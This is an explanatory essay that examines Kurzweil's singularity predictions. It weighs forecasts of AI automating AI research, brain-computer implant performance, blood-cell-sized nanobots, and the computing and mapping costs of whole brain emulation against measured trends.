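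Data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change training code and measure the result, but it suits biology less well because a measurement may take months.

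That difference raises doubts about whether automating AI research would lead to machines that are superhuman at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that the AI industry used to pursue general intelligence but now concentrates on coding and AI research. Skill at those may not carry over to other work, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas long before it is superhuman in general.

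Human judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. People are also becoming a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it. But Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, whereas an idea as important as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) appears only once every several years. It adds that judgement may be another skill that models acquire late. The results from its 127 well-chosen moments suggest that models' judgement still needs to improve.

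In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that the rate of growth in effective computing, which combines computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20 per cent and the forecasters' was 8 per cent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts do not directly conflict, because such a system might arrive without tripling the rate of progress.

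### Software, chip designs and chip factories

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several possible feedback loops in which AI improves AI. AI could make training more efficient, fine-tune its own model, or improve the software that gives the model its tools. It could also improve the hardware it runs on, by designing better chips for existing factories or developing better ways to make chips. In an early software example from 2022, an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply the tables of numbers that neural networks use.

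These loops run at very different speeds. A company can give its researchers a better model almost as soon as it exists, and changing the model's tools may take only days. Training a large new model from scratch can take three months or more. A better chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chips and companies have installed them. Improving the manufacturing process can require new equipment or a new factory. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

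The delay matters because gains compound. If each loop makes AI 30 per cent better, a three-month loop makes it about 36,000 times better in ten years, a two-year loop 3.7 times and a five-year loop 1.7 times. The slower loops could still matter if they remove the shortage that holds back the fastest one. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could cause an explosion, even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

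Money also links the loops, because more capable models earn more revenue, which buys more chips for experiments and training. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although investors still fund most of their spending. But money cannot remove every delay. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

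Ord calls the time taken by one trip around a loop its generation time, and shows that it changes what the growth equations imply. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous. If a system's ability *A* starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A² a year, it becomes infinite after one year. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each year, when the next model is ready, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is roughly double exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil claimed, and ability never becomes infinite.

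Infinite growth in finite time requires generations to keep shortening quickly enough. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so only a finite number fit into any period. If each lasts half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord shows that even a small fixed improvement in each generation would then make ability infinite.

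He thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum, because training, testing and manufacturing cannot become instantaneous. Growth would then stay finite but could still be very fast. With a generation time of three months, the 3.3-million-fold increase in the example above would take fifteen months, provided each model had enough chips and data to build the next.

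## Linking brains to computers

In the fourth step of the argument, people merge with machines through brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or do both. By late 2026 several companies were testing implants of this kind in paralysed people, who use them to move a cursor or speak through a computer. Kurzweil's merger would require a much more capable interface, one that could read and write at a very large number of points across the brain and keep working safely for decades. It would also have to give healthy people something that a screen and keyboard cannot, because few would otherwise agree to brain surgery.

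According to Mediafax, Kurzweil expects brain-computer interfaces to make artificial components part of how people make decisions during the 2030s. He predicts a millionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, mostly through nanobots that enter the brain through its capillaries, the smallest blood vessels.

### From nerve firing to text and movement

A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect the pulse as a tiny change in voltage. The implant amplifies the signal, filters out slower waves from the surrounding tissue and counts the pulses in short intervals, often about 20 milliseconds long. A program called a decoder turns those counts into a command.

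Researchers first have to fit the decoder to its user. They ask a paralysed person to try to follow a moving cursor with one hand, and record which neurons fire faster for each direction. Suppose neurons A and B both normally fire 10 times a second, A speeds up when the person tries to move right, and B speeds up for left. A simple decoder might move the cursor right by 0.2 centimetres a second for every extra pulse from A, and left by the same amount for every extra pulse from B. If A fires 25 times a second and B fires 8 times, the cursor moves right at 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4 centimetres a second. Real decoders combine many more neurons, most of which respond to several directions.

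Speech needs an extra stage. The user tries to say sentences shown on a screen, and a neural network learns to estimate, many times a second, which speech sound the person is attempting. A language model then chooses the most probable words. If the network cannot tell "coffee" from "copy", the language model chooses "coffee" when the preceding words are "a cup of". Because the language model supplies part of the text, it can sometimes produce a fluent sentence that the user never intended.

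Extra electrodes mostly reduce noise in the estimate. If the noise at each electrode is independent, averaging over a thousand times as many electrodes reduces it about 32-fold, which adds only five bits to each measurement of a given movement (2^5 = 32). Electrodes in new regions can add other kinds of information, but accuracy still tends to rise slowly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a similar pattern in computer models of brain tissue, where steady gains in predicting neural activity require exponentially more channels.

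### Human implants in late 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, has implanted its experimental device in more than 30 people. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the brain, and a wireless unit in the skull sends out the signals. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let the company start its first pivotal trial, a large study the agency requires before a device can be sold. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Neuralink announced the trial in November 2026 but did not give its size or length.

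Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. The user clicks on whichever square lights up in a grid. Picking one square out of 1,024 (2^10) conveys 10 bits, so one correct click a second gives 10 bits a second. Wrong clicks lower the score. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own figures, gives 8 to 10 bits a second for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several Neuralink users have matched that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters.

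Keeping the electrodes in place has been harder. In the weeks after Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, had surgery in 2024, several electrode threads slipped out of his brain. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* reports that his bit rate fell, and that the company more than restored it by changing the software that reads the signals. Neuralink later changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also reports no serious adverse events caused by the device.

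Neuralink's rival Synchron avoids opening the skull. Doctors thread its mesh tube, the Stentrode, through the jugular vein into a vein beside the brain's movement area. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that six participants went a year without a device-related serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels, and that implantation took a median of 20 minutes. But the vein wall and the greater distance from the neurons blur the signal, and the device has only 16 electrodes. Users can point, click and send messages, but much more slowly than Neuralink's users can.

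Synchron began testing a wireless second version of its implant with even fewer electrodes in spring 2026, then paused the trial. According to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), the company blamed poor performance in the lead that carries signals from the implant to its electronics. It said it had found no safety problem and the FDA had not ordered the pause. Synchron is developing another device that will go "beyond the blood vessels", which suggests it has found the veins too limiting.

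University teams have produced the best published results for speech. In 2023, Willett and colleagues at Stanford University decoded 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, and Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded 78 from a woman who had had a stroke. Both systems got about one word in four wrong. In 2024, Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to 2.5 per cent for a man with ALS, who used the implant for ordinary conversation at about 32 words a minute.

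The last column below converts words to bits by assuming five letters a word and one bit per letter. A letter of English carries so little information because the letters before it make it easy to predict. The conversion ignores errors.

| Implant | Electrodes used | Words per minute | Wrong words | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 128 | 62 | 24% | 5.2 |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 253 | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
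| Davis, 2024 | 256 | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 1,024 | up to 40 | not published | 3.3 |
| Ordinary conversation | – | about 160 | – | 13 |

The implant with the most electrodes is not the fastest, mainly because it sits in the hand area and its users spell out words. Any of these rates is an enormous gain for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person who switched from talking to using any of these implants would communicate at most half as fast.

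Companies are now turning the laboratory speech systems, whose cables pass through the skin, into wireless products. Paradromics (2026) says that its first long-term user, who received the implant in June 2026, can send texts and make phone calls in a synthetic voice. Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant* says that the implant has more than 400 electrodes and that the trial will include ten people. The system also worked when the woman only imagined speaking. Paradromics can also detect words she hears, so the decoder has to separate what she wants to say from all other activity in her language areas.

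The first implant to win commercial approval is much simpler, with eight electrodes that rest on the membrane over the brain. China's regulator approved the system, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, for restoring some hand movement after spinal cord injury, according to Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026). Companies can succeed with medical devices that do one thing reliably using a handful of channels, so commercial success will not necessarily push them towards the millions of channels a merger needs.

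Some evidence on long-term safety comes from BrainGate, an American research consortium, which reported in 2023 on 14 people whose implants had stayed in for an average of 872 days, or about 2.4 years. None had needed the device removed because of a safety problem. But people who merged with machines in their thirties would need implants that lasted for decades, or repeated operations to replace them.

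### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology argue that the main limit on communication between people and machines lies in the person. They compared the information rates of typing, speaking, memorising digits, solving a Rubik's cube and other tasks, and found that most are about 10 bits a second. A typist working at 120 words a minute, for example, types 10 letters a second, each carrying about one bit.

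The senses take in far more information. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* repeats their calculation for the eye. Each cone, a light-sensitive cell used for colour vision, passes on about 270 bits a second, so 6 million cones produce about 1.6 billion. When a typist copies a page, the brain therefore reduces the input from one eye by a factor of more than 100 million before choosing the next key. If 10 bits a second is the limit on what people can decide to express, a faster output channel would be idle most of the time.

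The estimate depends on what counts as information. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that it covers only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person hits but not how hard they hit it. The figure also leaves out all the muscle control needed to move a finger. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain handles much more than 10 bits a second when it moves and balances the body. They are right about the brain as a whole, but those extra bits are of little use to a person who wants to send a message to a computer.

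A more important objection is that all the measurements depend on the body. People might form plans or meanings faster than their mouths or fingers can express them, and Jiang accepts that nobody has yet measured how fast this inner activity is. Other evidence suggests it is not enormously faster than what people can express. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how quickly and how unpredictably they showed people stimuli, and estimated from the errors that people can select and prioritise 3 to 4 bits of information a second. *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness at 100 bits a second or less. If people could transmit all 100, they would express themselves about ten times as fast as they do now, which is far short of a millionfold increase.

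Jiang adds that users must recognise and approve a decoded thought before it counts as their own statement. A decoder will pick up some words the person considered and rejected. Prediction can reduce the number of choices, as it does on a phone keyboard, but checking the predictions takes attention.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a data rate of more than 200 bits a second in sheep, 10 to 20 times the rates in human trials by Neuralink and BrainGate. Paradromics played sounds to the sheep and worked out from their brain signals which ones they had heard. The result shows that the hardware can carry a great deal of information out of the brain, but not that a person could deliberately communicate at that rate.

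Kurzweil's version might avoid the limit because the machine would do part of the thinking, so it and the brain would not need to exchange finished messages. The two halves of the brain already work this way, exchanging signals through about 200 million nerve fibres without first putting a thought into words. A machine connected as closely might feel like an extension of the brain rather than a faster phone, and the 10-bit estimate is little help in judging whether that is possible. But such a link would need many millions of channels carrying signals in both directions.

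### Writing to the brain

The most successful interfaces so far send signals into the nervous system rather than record signals from it. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses on about 20 electrodes beside the auditory nerve, and more than a million people have received one. Surgeons also place electrodes deep in the brain to control the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

Cochlear implants work because the nerve endings in the inner ear lie in order of pitch. An electrode's position therefore determines roughly which note the user hears, and the brain learns to make sense of the rest over several months. Researchers have used the same approach for touch and sight, producing a sensation on a particular finger or a spot of light at a particular place. They know of no comparable map for facts or ideas. An electrode's current also spreads to many neurons, including neighbours with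 different functions.

Jiang thinks physical skills would be especially hard to write into a brain. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Copied into someone else, it would send commands that don't fit that person's body. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written in directly.

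Kurzweil's plan partly avoids this difficulty. He points out that one computer can copy in seconds what another has learned, and he expects the artificial part of a joined mind to keep that ability. A person could then download French into the machine part without changing the neurons. The connection would still have to let the biological part use French as easily as a native language, or the person would have a convenient translator without knowing French.

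For someone who can see, an implant that writes information into the brain would have to deliver something other than pictures and text to be worth having. According to *The restless brain*, the optic nerves carry about a million bits a second out of the eyes, and about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where the signal arrives. A screen can already fill this channel without surgery.

### Reading the brain through the skull

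Investors have recently backed several companies that hope to avoid implants in brain tissue. The largest is Merge Labs, whose founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026 from backers including OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* that brain interfaces will give people a more natural way to use AI. Musk goes further and presents merging as a way for people to keep up with AI.

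Merge Labs plans to connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and to send the signals by ultrasound. It has not described a working device. One possible method comes from earlier research by its co-founder Mikhail Shapiro, who made cells visible to ultrasound using gas vesicles, tiny air-filled protein shells found in some bacteria. If neurons made similar proteins that changed with their activity, a scanner outside the brain could detect the change. The neurons would need extra genes to make these proteins, so even without electrodes the method would alter the brain permanently or for a long time.

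In a statement reproduced in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* (2026), the company says that bandwidth and coverage of the brain must rise by several orders of magnitude, and it thinks of the project in terms of decades. That timetable is much slower than Kurzweil's, even though the company has reason to sound optimistic.

Other companies use ultrasound to follow blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to build a device that does this with existing ultrasound chips. In June, Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presented a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull using microscopic bubbles in the blood. The work did not decode thoughts.

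Aleph says that physics would allow a million separate pixels across the brain. Each would cover about 86,000 neurons. Blood flow takes a second or more to respond, whereas neurons fire in milliseconds. A scanner that measures blood flow might reveal what someone is looking at, but it could not follow individual neurons, however good its software became.

Headsets that record electrical activity through the scalp (EEG) give a still coarser signal, but it is enough for some purposes. Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a headset that detects when a stroke patient intends to move a weak hand and triggers a motorised brace to open or close it. The coarse signal is enough because the system only has to detect whether the patient is trying to move. After 12 weeks of use at home, 55.5 per cent of users had improved by a clinically meaningful amount, compared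 with 9.6 per cent of people doing ordinary exercises. The trial included only 62 people and tested the headset and brace together.

### From a thousand channels to every neuron

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. The record was then a few hundred. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) reports that electrode recordings kept to the predicted pace over the following decade. Stevenson has since shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 6 years, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, using a larger set of papers published since 1990, estimates 5.2 years. For optical methods, which use microscopes to detect neurons lighting up as they fire, it estimates 1.6 years.

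An implant that starts with 1,000 channels in 2026 and records one neuron per channel needs about 10 doublings to reach a million neurons and 26.4 to reach all 86 billion in the brain. The table also includes 200 million, the approximate number of fibres that join the brain's two halves.

| Doubling time | 1 million | 200 million | 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years (original estimate) | 2100 | 2156 | 2221 |
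| 6 years (Stevenson's update) | 2086 | 2132 | 2184 |
| 5.2 years (electrodes since 1990) | 2078 | 2118 | 2163 |
| 1.6 years (optical methods) | 2042 | 2054 | 2068 |

For electrodes to reach a million channels by 2045, their doubling time would have to fall to 1.9 years, or to 13 months for 200 million channels and about 9 months to cover every neuron. They would have to improve about three to seven times as fast as they have since 1990.

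Even the slower rows may overestimate progress in people. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings used Neuropixels, thin silicon probes that researchers mostly use in animals for limited periods. A human implant also has to survive in the body, stay cool and send its data out through the skin. According to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied, so the points on the graph are not strictly comparable.

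The optical trend fits Kurzweil's date much better, but it describes what researchers can see in a small or exposed brain and cannot simply be extended to a living person's. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) put the optical record at about 100,000 neurons. Doubling that every 1.6 years would reach 86 billion in about 2045, which is Kurzweil's date. The record came from larval zebrafish, which are transparent, and the microscope took 1.25 seconds to scan the brain once, far too slow to see individual pulses. Light scatters within about a millimetre in a mammal's brain, and the neurons usually need an added gene to make them glow.

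Today's implants reach a tiny part of the brain. According to Aleph, 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of it. This estimate is generous because it assumes that each electrode captures 860 neurons. If each captured only one, the share would be 860 times smaller.

### Kurzweil's nanobots

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected people to swallow or be injected with nanobots the size of blood cells, rather than have surgeons install billions of electrodes. Billions of nanobots would travel through the capillaries, settle near neurons and form a wireless network. They could replace signals from the eyes and skin with signals from a virtual world, or create new connections between distant neurons. They would all leave on command. He expected them by around 2030, and also wanted them to scan brains for copying.

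The date rests on his estimate of 5.6-fold shrinkage per decade, which comes to 5.6 × 5.6 × 5.6, or about 176-fold, over three decades. A device 1 millimetre (1,000 micrometres) long in 2000 would shrink as follows:

| Year | Length in micrometres |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,000 |
| 2010 | 179 |
| 2020 | 32 |
| 2030 | 5.7 |

A red blood cell is about 8 micrometres across, so the projected shrinkage would produce robots of that size by the predicted date. Kurzweil thought the rate of shrinkage was rising, which would bring the date forward. But the trend came largely from electronics, and a robot that small would also have to move, find power and survive in blood, which electronic parts don't have to do.

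In December 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan presented what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots. Each is about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, has a computer and a temperature sensor, and swims by pushing charged particles through the surrounding liquid. At Kurzweil's rate of shrinkage, robots would have been about 13 micrometres long in 2025, and this one is more than 20 times that length. Its volume is about 26,000 times that of a sphere 6 micrometres across. If robots now shrink at his rate, they will reach blood-cell size in about 2048.

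Simpler devices have come closest to Kurzweil's injection. Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made electronic devices smaller than a cell, attached them to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. In results published in 2025, the immune cells carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain, where near-infrared light from outside the head powered them to stimulate nearby neurons. The devices do not compute, record or steer themselves.

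A group at Cornell University built a complete wireless recorder, about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, that worked in mice for more than a year. It receives power and returns data by light, but researchers had to place it in the brain. The smallest devices can reach the brain through the blood, and larger ones can record from it or run a program, but nobody has combined these abilities in a device the size of a blood cell.

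### Power, messages and the immune system

Even robots of the right size might not fit in the numbers Kurzweil wants. The brain contains roughly 600 kilometres of capillaries, most of them barely wide enough for a red blood cell. A billion robots, each 6 micrometres long, would take up 6 kilometres if placed end to end, or 1 per cent of that length. One for every neuron would take up 516 kilometres and leave little room for blood. A trillion would take up 6,000 kilometres, ten times the length available.

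With a billion robots, each would have to serve about 86 neurons. That is conceivable, because most neurons lie within about 20 micrometres of a capillary, and Synchron's implant already records from inside a blood vessel. But red cells fold to pass through narrow capillaries, so a rigid robot of the same size could get stuck and cause a tiny stroke.

Each robot also needs power. The Pennsylvania robot runs on about 75 nanowatts of light, which is extremely little for a computer, but a billion of them would use 75 watts, nearly four times as much as the brain, and all of it would turn into heat inside the head. If the solar cells shrank with the robot, each robot would collect only about 0.035 nanowatts under the same light. That would solve the heat problem but leave the computer with almost no power. Very little light gets through the skull in any case, so designers have suggested that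 nanobots could burn glucose from the blood, as cells do.

Communication becomes harder as devices shrink. An efficient radio antenna is usually about a quarter of a wavelength long, so a 6-micrometre robot would need far-infrared radiation with a wavelength of about 24 micrometres, which water absorbs within a small fraction of a millimetre. Longer waves would pass through the brain, but such a small antenna would send and receive them very inefficiently. Robots might pass messages between neighbours until they reached larger relays, but this would use more power. Kurzweil's essay says that the basic methods of communication were already feasible and that only size and cost stood in the way, but radio stops working at this size.

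Immune cells in the liver and spleen remove many foreign particles from the blood, and scar tissue often forms around a brain implant and pushes neurons away from the electrodes. Sarkar's group avoided immune attack in mice by attaching its devices to mouse immune cells. These cells can also squeeze through vessel walls, carrying the devices with them, so this approach may be more practical than a free-swimming robot.

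### Drexler against Smalley

Nanobots far smaller than a cell would probably require a new way of making things. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed using assemblers, machines that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position and join them to a growing object, atom by atom. Since assemblers could build more assemblers, they could quickly become numerous and cheap.

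Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such a machine could not work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the place where the bond forms, and an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers would be too fat to fit because they too are made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

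Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by joining the right pieces in the right order, and they don't need a finger for every atom. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted the example but objected that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon chip. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would guide molecules mechanically instead of letting them drift into place, but he could not point to a working example.

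Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, because living cells position molecules without them. Smalley's question about chemistry is still unanswered. Scientists have used the tips of special microscopes to move single atoms and form individual bonds, but slowly and on carefully prepared surfaces. This is far from a machine that builds copies of itself. A 2006 review for the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve. Kurzweil sided with Drexler in his 2005 book.

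Kurzweil's nanobots may not need assemblers. Modern chip factories fit about 200 million transistors into a square millimetre, or nearly 6,000 on a blood-cell-sized disc 6 micrometres across, as many as a microprocessor had in the mid-1970s. The Pennsylvania robots cost about a penny each. At the same price per unit of area, a billion robots the size of a blood cell would cost around $5,000, although the most advanced chips are more expensive. Assemblers would matter for the trillions of positions that Kurzweil also mentions, because each robot would have to be much smaller than a blood cell, with room for only a few transistors.

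## Copying a brain into a computer

A body that never aged could still die in a fire or a car crash, so the greatest extension of life in this argument depends on copying the mind. If a computer could store everything that makes up a person's mind, the mind could outlast any body. Kurzweil compares this to moving files from an old computer to a new one. The files survive the old computer, but a person's "mind file" is now lost when the brain dies.

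Suppose someone keeps three copies of a brain file in different places, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and replaces lost copies at the end of each year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The real risk would be higher, because a war or a storage company's bankruptcy could destroy all the copies at once. Kurzweil adds that old data formats become unreadable, so somebody would have to keep converting the file.

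### From a brain to a program

Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how researchers hope to make one. The main steps are:

1. Preserve the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
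3. Trace every neuron from slice to slice with AI software, and have people correct the errors. This gives a wiring diagram, or connectome, of all the neurons and the synapses that connect them.
4. Infer how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or suppresses the next neuron, and how each neuron responds to its inputs.
5. Simulate the whole network, and connect it to a real or virtual body.

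The second step destroys the brain. Kurzweil thought nanobots would eventually scan living brains from the inside, but he expected slicing to be used first, preferably on a brain frozen shortly before its owner would have died.

### How much computing a brain needs

Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, assuming that each of its 10^14 connections performs 200. The 200 is probably the least certain part of the estimate. Neurons fire only about once a second on average, so counting one calculation for each signal that crosses a connection gives a total of about 10^14 per second.

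Estimates cover a huge range, mainly because they are for different things. Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain and also got about 10^14. In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities. A program could do that without working the way a brain does. An emulation has to reproduce a particular person's brain, and for that a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10^18 upwards, depending on how much biological detail matters.

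The last two columns show when $1,000 buys each amount, one following Kurzweil's curve and the other following the pace Epoch AI has measured for 8-bit chips, a doubling every 1.7 years.

| Calculations per second | What the computer reproduces | Kurzweil's curve | Measured pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | The brain's abilities (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Activity at each connection (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2037 |
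| 10^18 | The firing of simplified neurons | 2028 | 2047 |
| 10^22 | Electrical activity inside each neuron | 2039 | 2070 |
| 10^25 | Each neuron's chemistry as well | 2046 | 2086 |

The later rows are optimistic, because detailed biological models usually need more precise numbers than 8 bits allow.

Zanichelli and colleagues say that simulations of mammal brains now run short of memory and fast links between chips before they run short of processing power. Storing just four bytes for each of 10^14 connections takes 400 terabytes. By Kurzweil's estimate, ten Nvidia H100 chips can do a brain's calculations, but it takes about 5,000 of them to hold 400 terabytes in memory.

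### Flies, mice and the volume gap

In 2024, researchers published the wiring diagram of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), followed in September 2026. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), and more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The two connection totals are not directly comparable because the teams counted connections by different rules.

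The MICrONS project published the best-known map from a mammal in 2025. It covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and includes more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare what the neurons did with how they were connected.

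A human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, is 1.2 million times as large as the one-cubic-millimetre mouse sample. Imaging the sample took about six months, so the same set of microscopes would need roughly 600,000 years to image a human brain. The images of the mouse tissue fill about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 × 10^15 bytes), and those of a human brain at the same resolution would fill about 2 × 10^21 bytes. Kurzweil estimated that the finished mind file would take up thousands of trillions of bytes, about as much as the images of the mouse sample. Researchers could delete the brain images after tracing the neurons, but they would have to store and process them first.

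Correcting the tracing is also slow. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), the male fly map took ten years and required 44 person-years of proofreading. At that rate, proofreading the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 23 million person-years. AI should reduce the work per neuron, but mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated in shape than a fly's.

Kurzweil expected complete maps of the human brain to be possible in the 2020s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, halving about every 5.3 years. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Reducing that to $1 billion would take 13 more halvings, or until about 2094 at the past rate. The cost would have to halve every five months to reach $1 billion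 by the end of 2030, or every 18 months to reach it by 2045. The past rate is based on only two data points from different animals, so 2094 is a very rough date. Automatic proofreading could bring that date forward by decades.

### Same wiring, different behaviour

A complete diagram of which neurons connect to which still does not determine what a brain will do. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and each fires when its input reaches 1. With the same wiring, what happens depends on how strong each connection is and whether it excites or suppresses the other neuron. If each connection delivers an input of 1.2, a single pulse keeps circulating, which is one way a network might hold a memory. If each delivers 0.8, the pulse stops immediately. If A excites B but B suppresses A, each fires once and the activity stops.

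Electron microscope images give some clues to the strength of synapses, since larger ones tend to be stronger. But they show little about the receptors and ion channels (molecular gates for electric charge) that determine how a neuron responds. Zanichelli and colleagues add that most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Recording a living brain's activity would fill many of these gaps, but nobody has recorded every pulse from even 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but 40 years after its first wiring diagram, models reproduce only some of its behaviours.

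The fly results are more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the female fly's map. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. It adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total and fires if the total reaches a threshold. DigitalToo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) says that AI inferred whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which a fly needs to start feeding, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. The wiring must therefore determine a good deal about feeding. But the path from taste to mouth is short, and the model's connections do not change with experience, so it cannot show whether a copy would keep an animal's memories or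 go on learning.

In March 2026, Shiu's company, Eon Systems, connected the model to a virtual fly that walks, feeds and grooms itself. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events such as touching food into input for the sensory neurons and reads a few output neurons that control turning, forward speed and feeding. The virtual body's software, rather than the copied brain, therefore produces most of the detail of each movement. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon published its brain code but not the new code that connects the brain to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

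After the male fly map came out, a student at Georgia Tech used GPT-6 Astra to put a virtual fly into the game Minecraft within two days. Other hobbyists had flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song and made little use of what it saw. AI can clearly speed up the programming, but that took only days of work after the ten years spent making the map.

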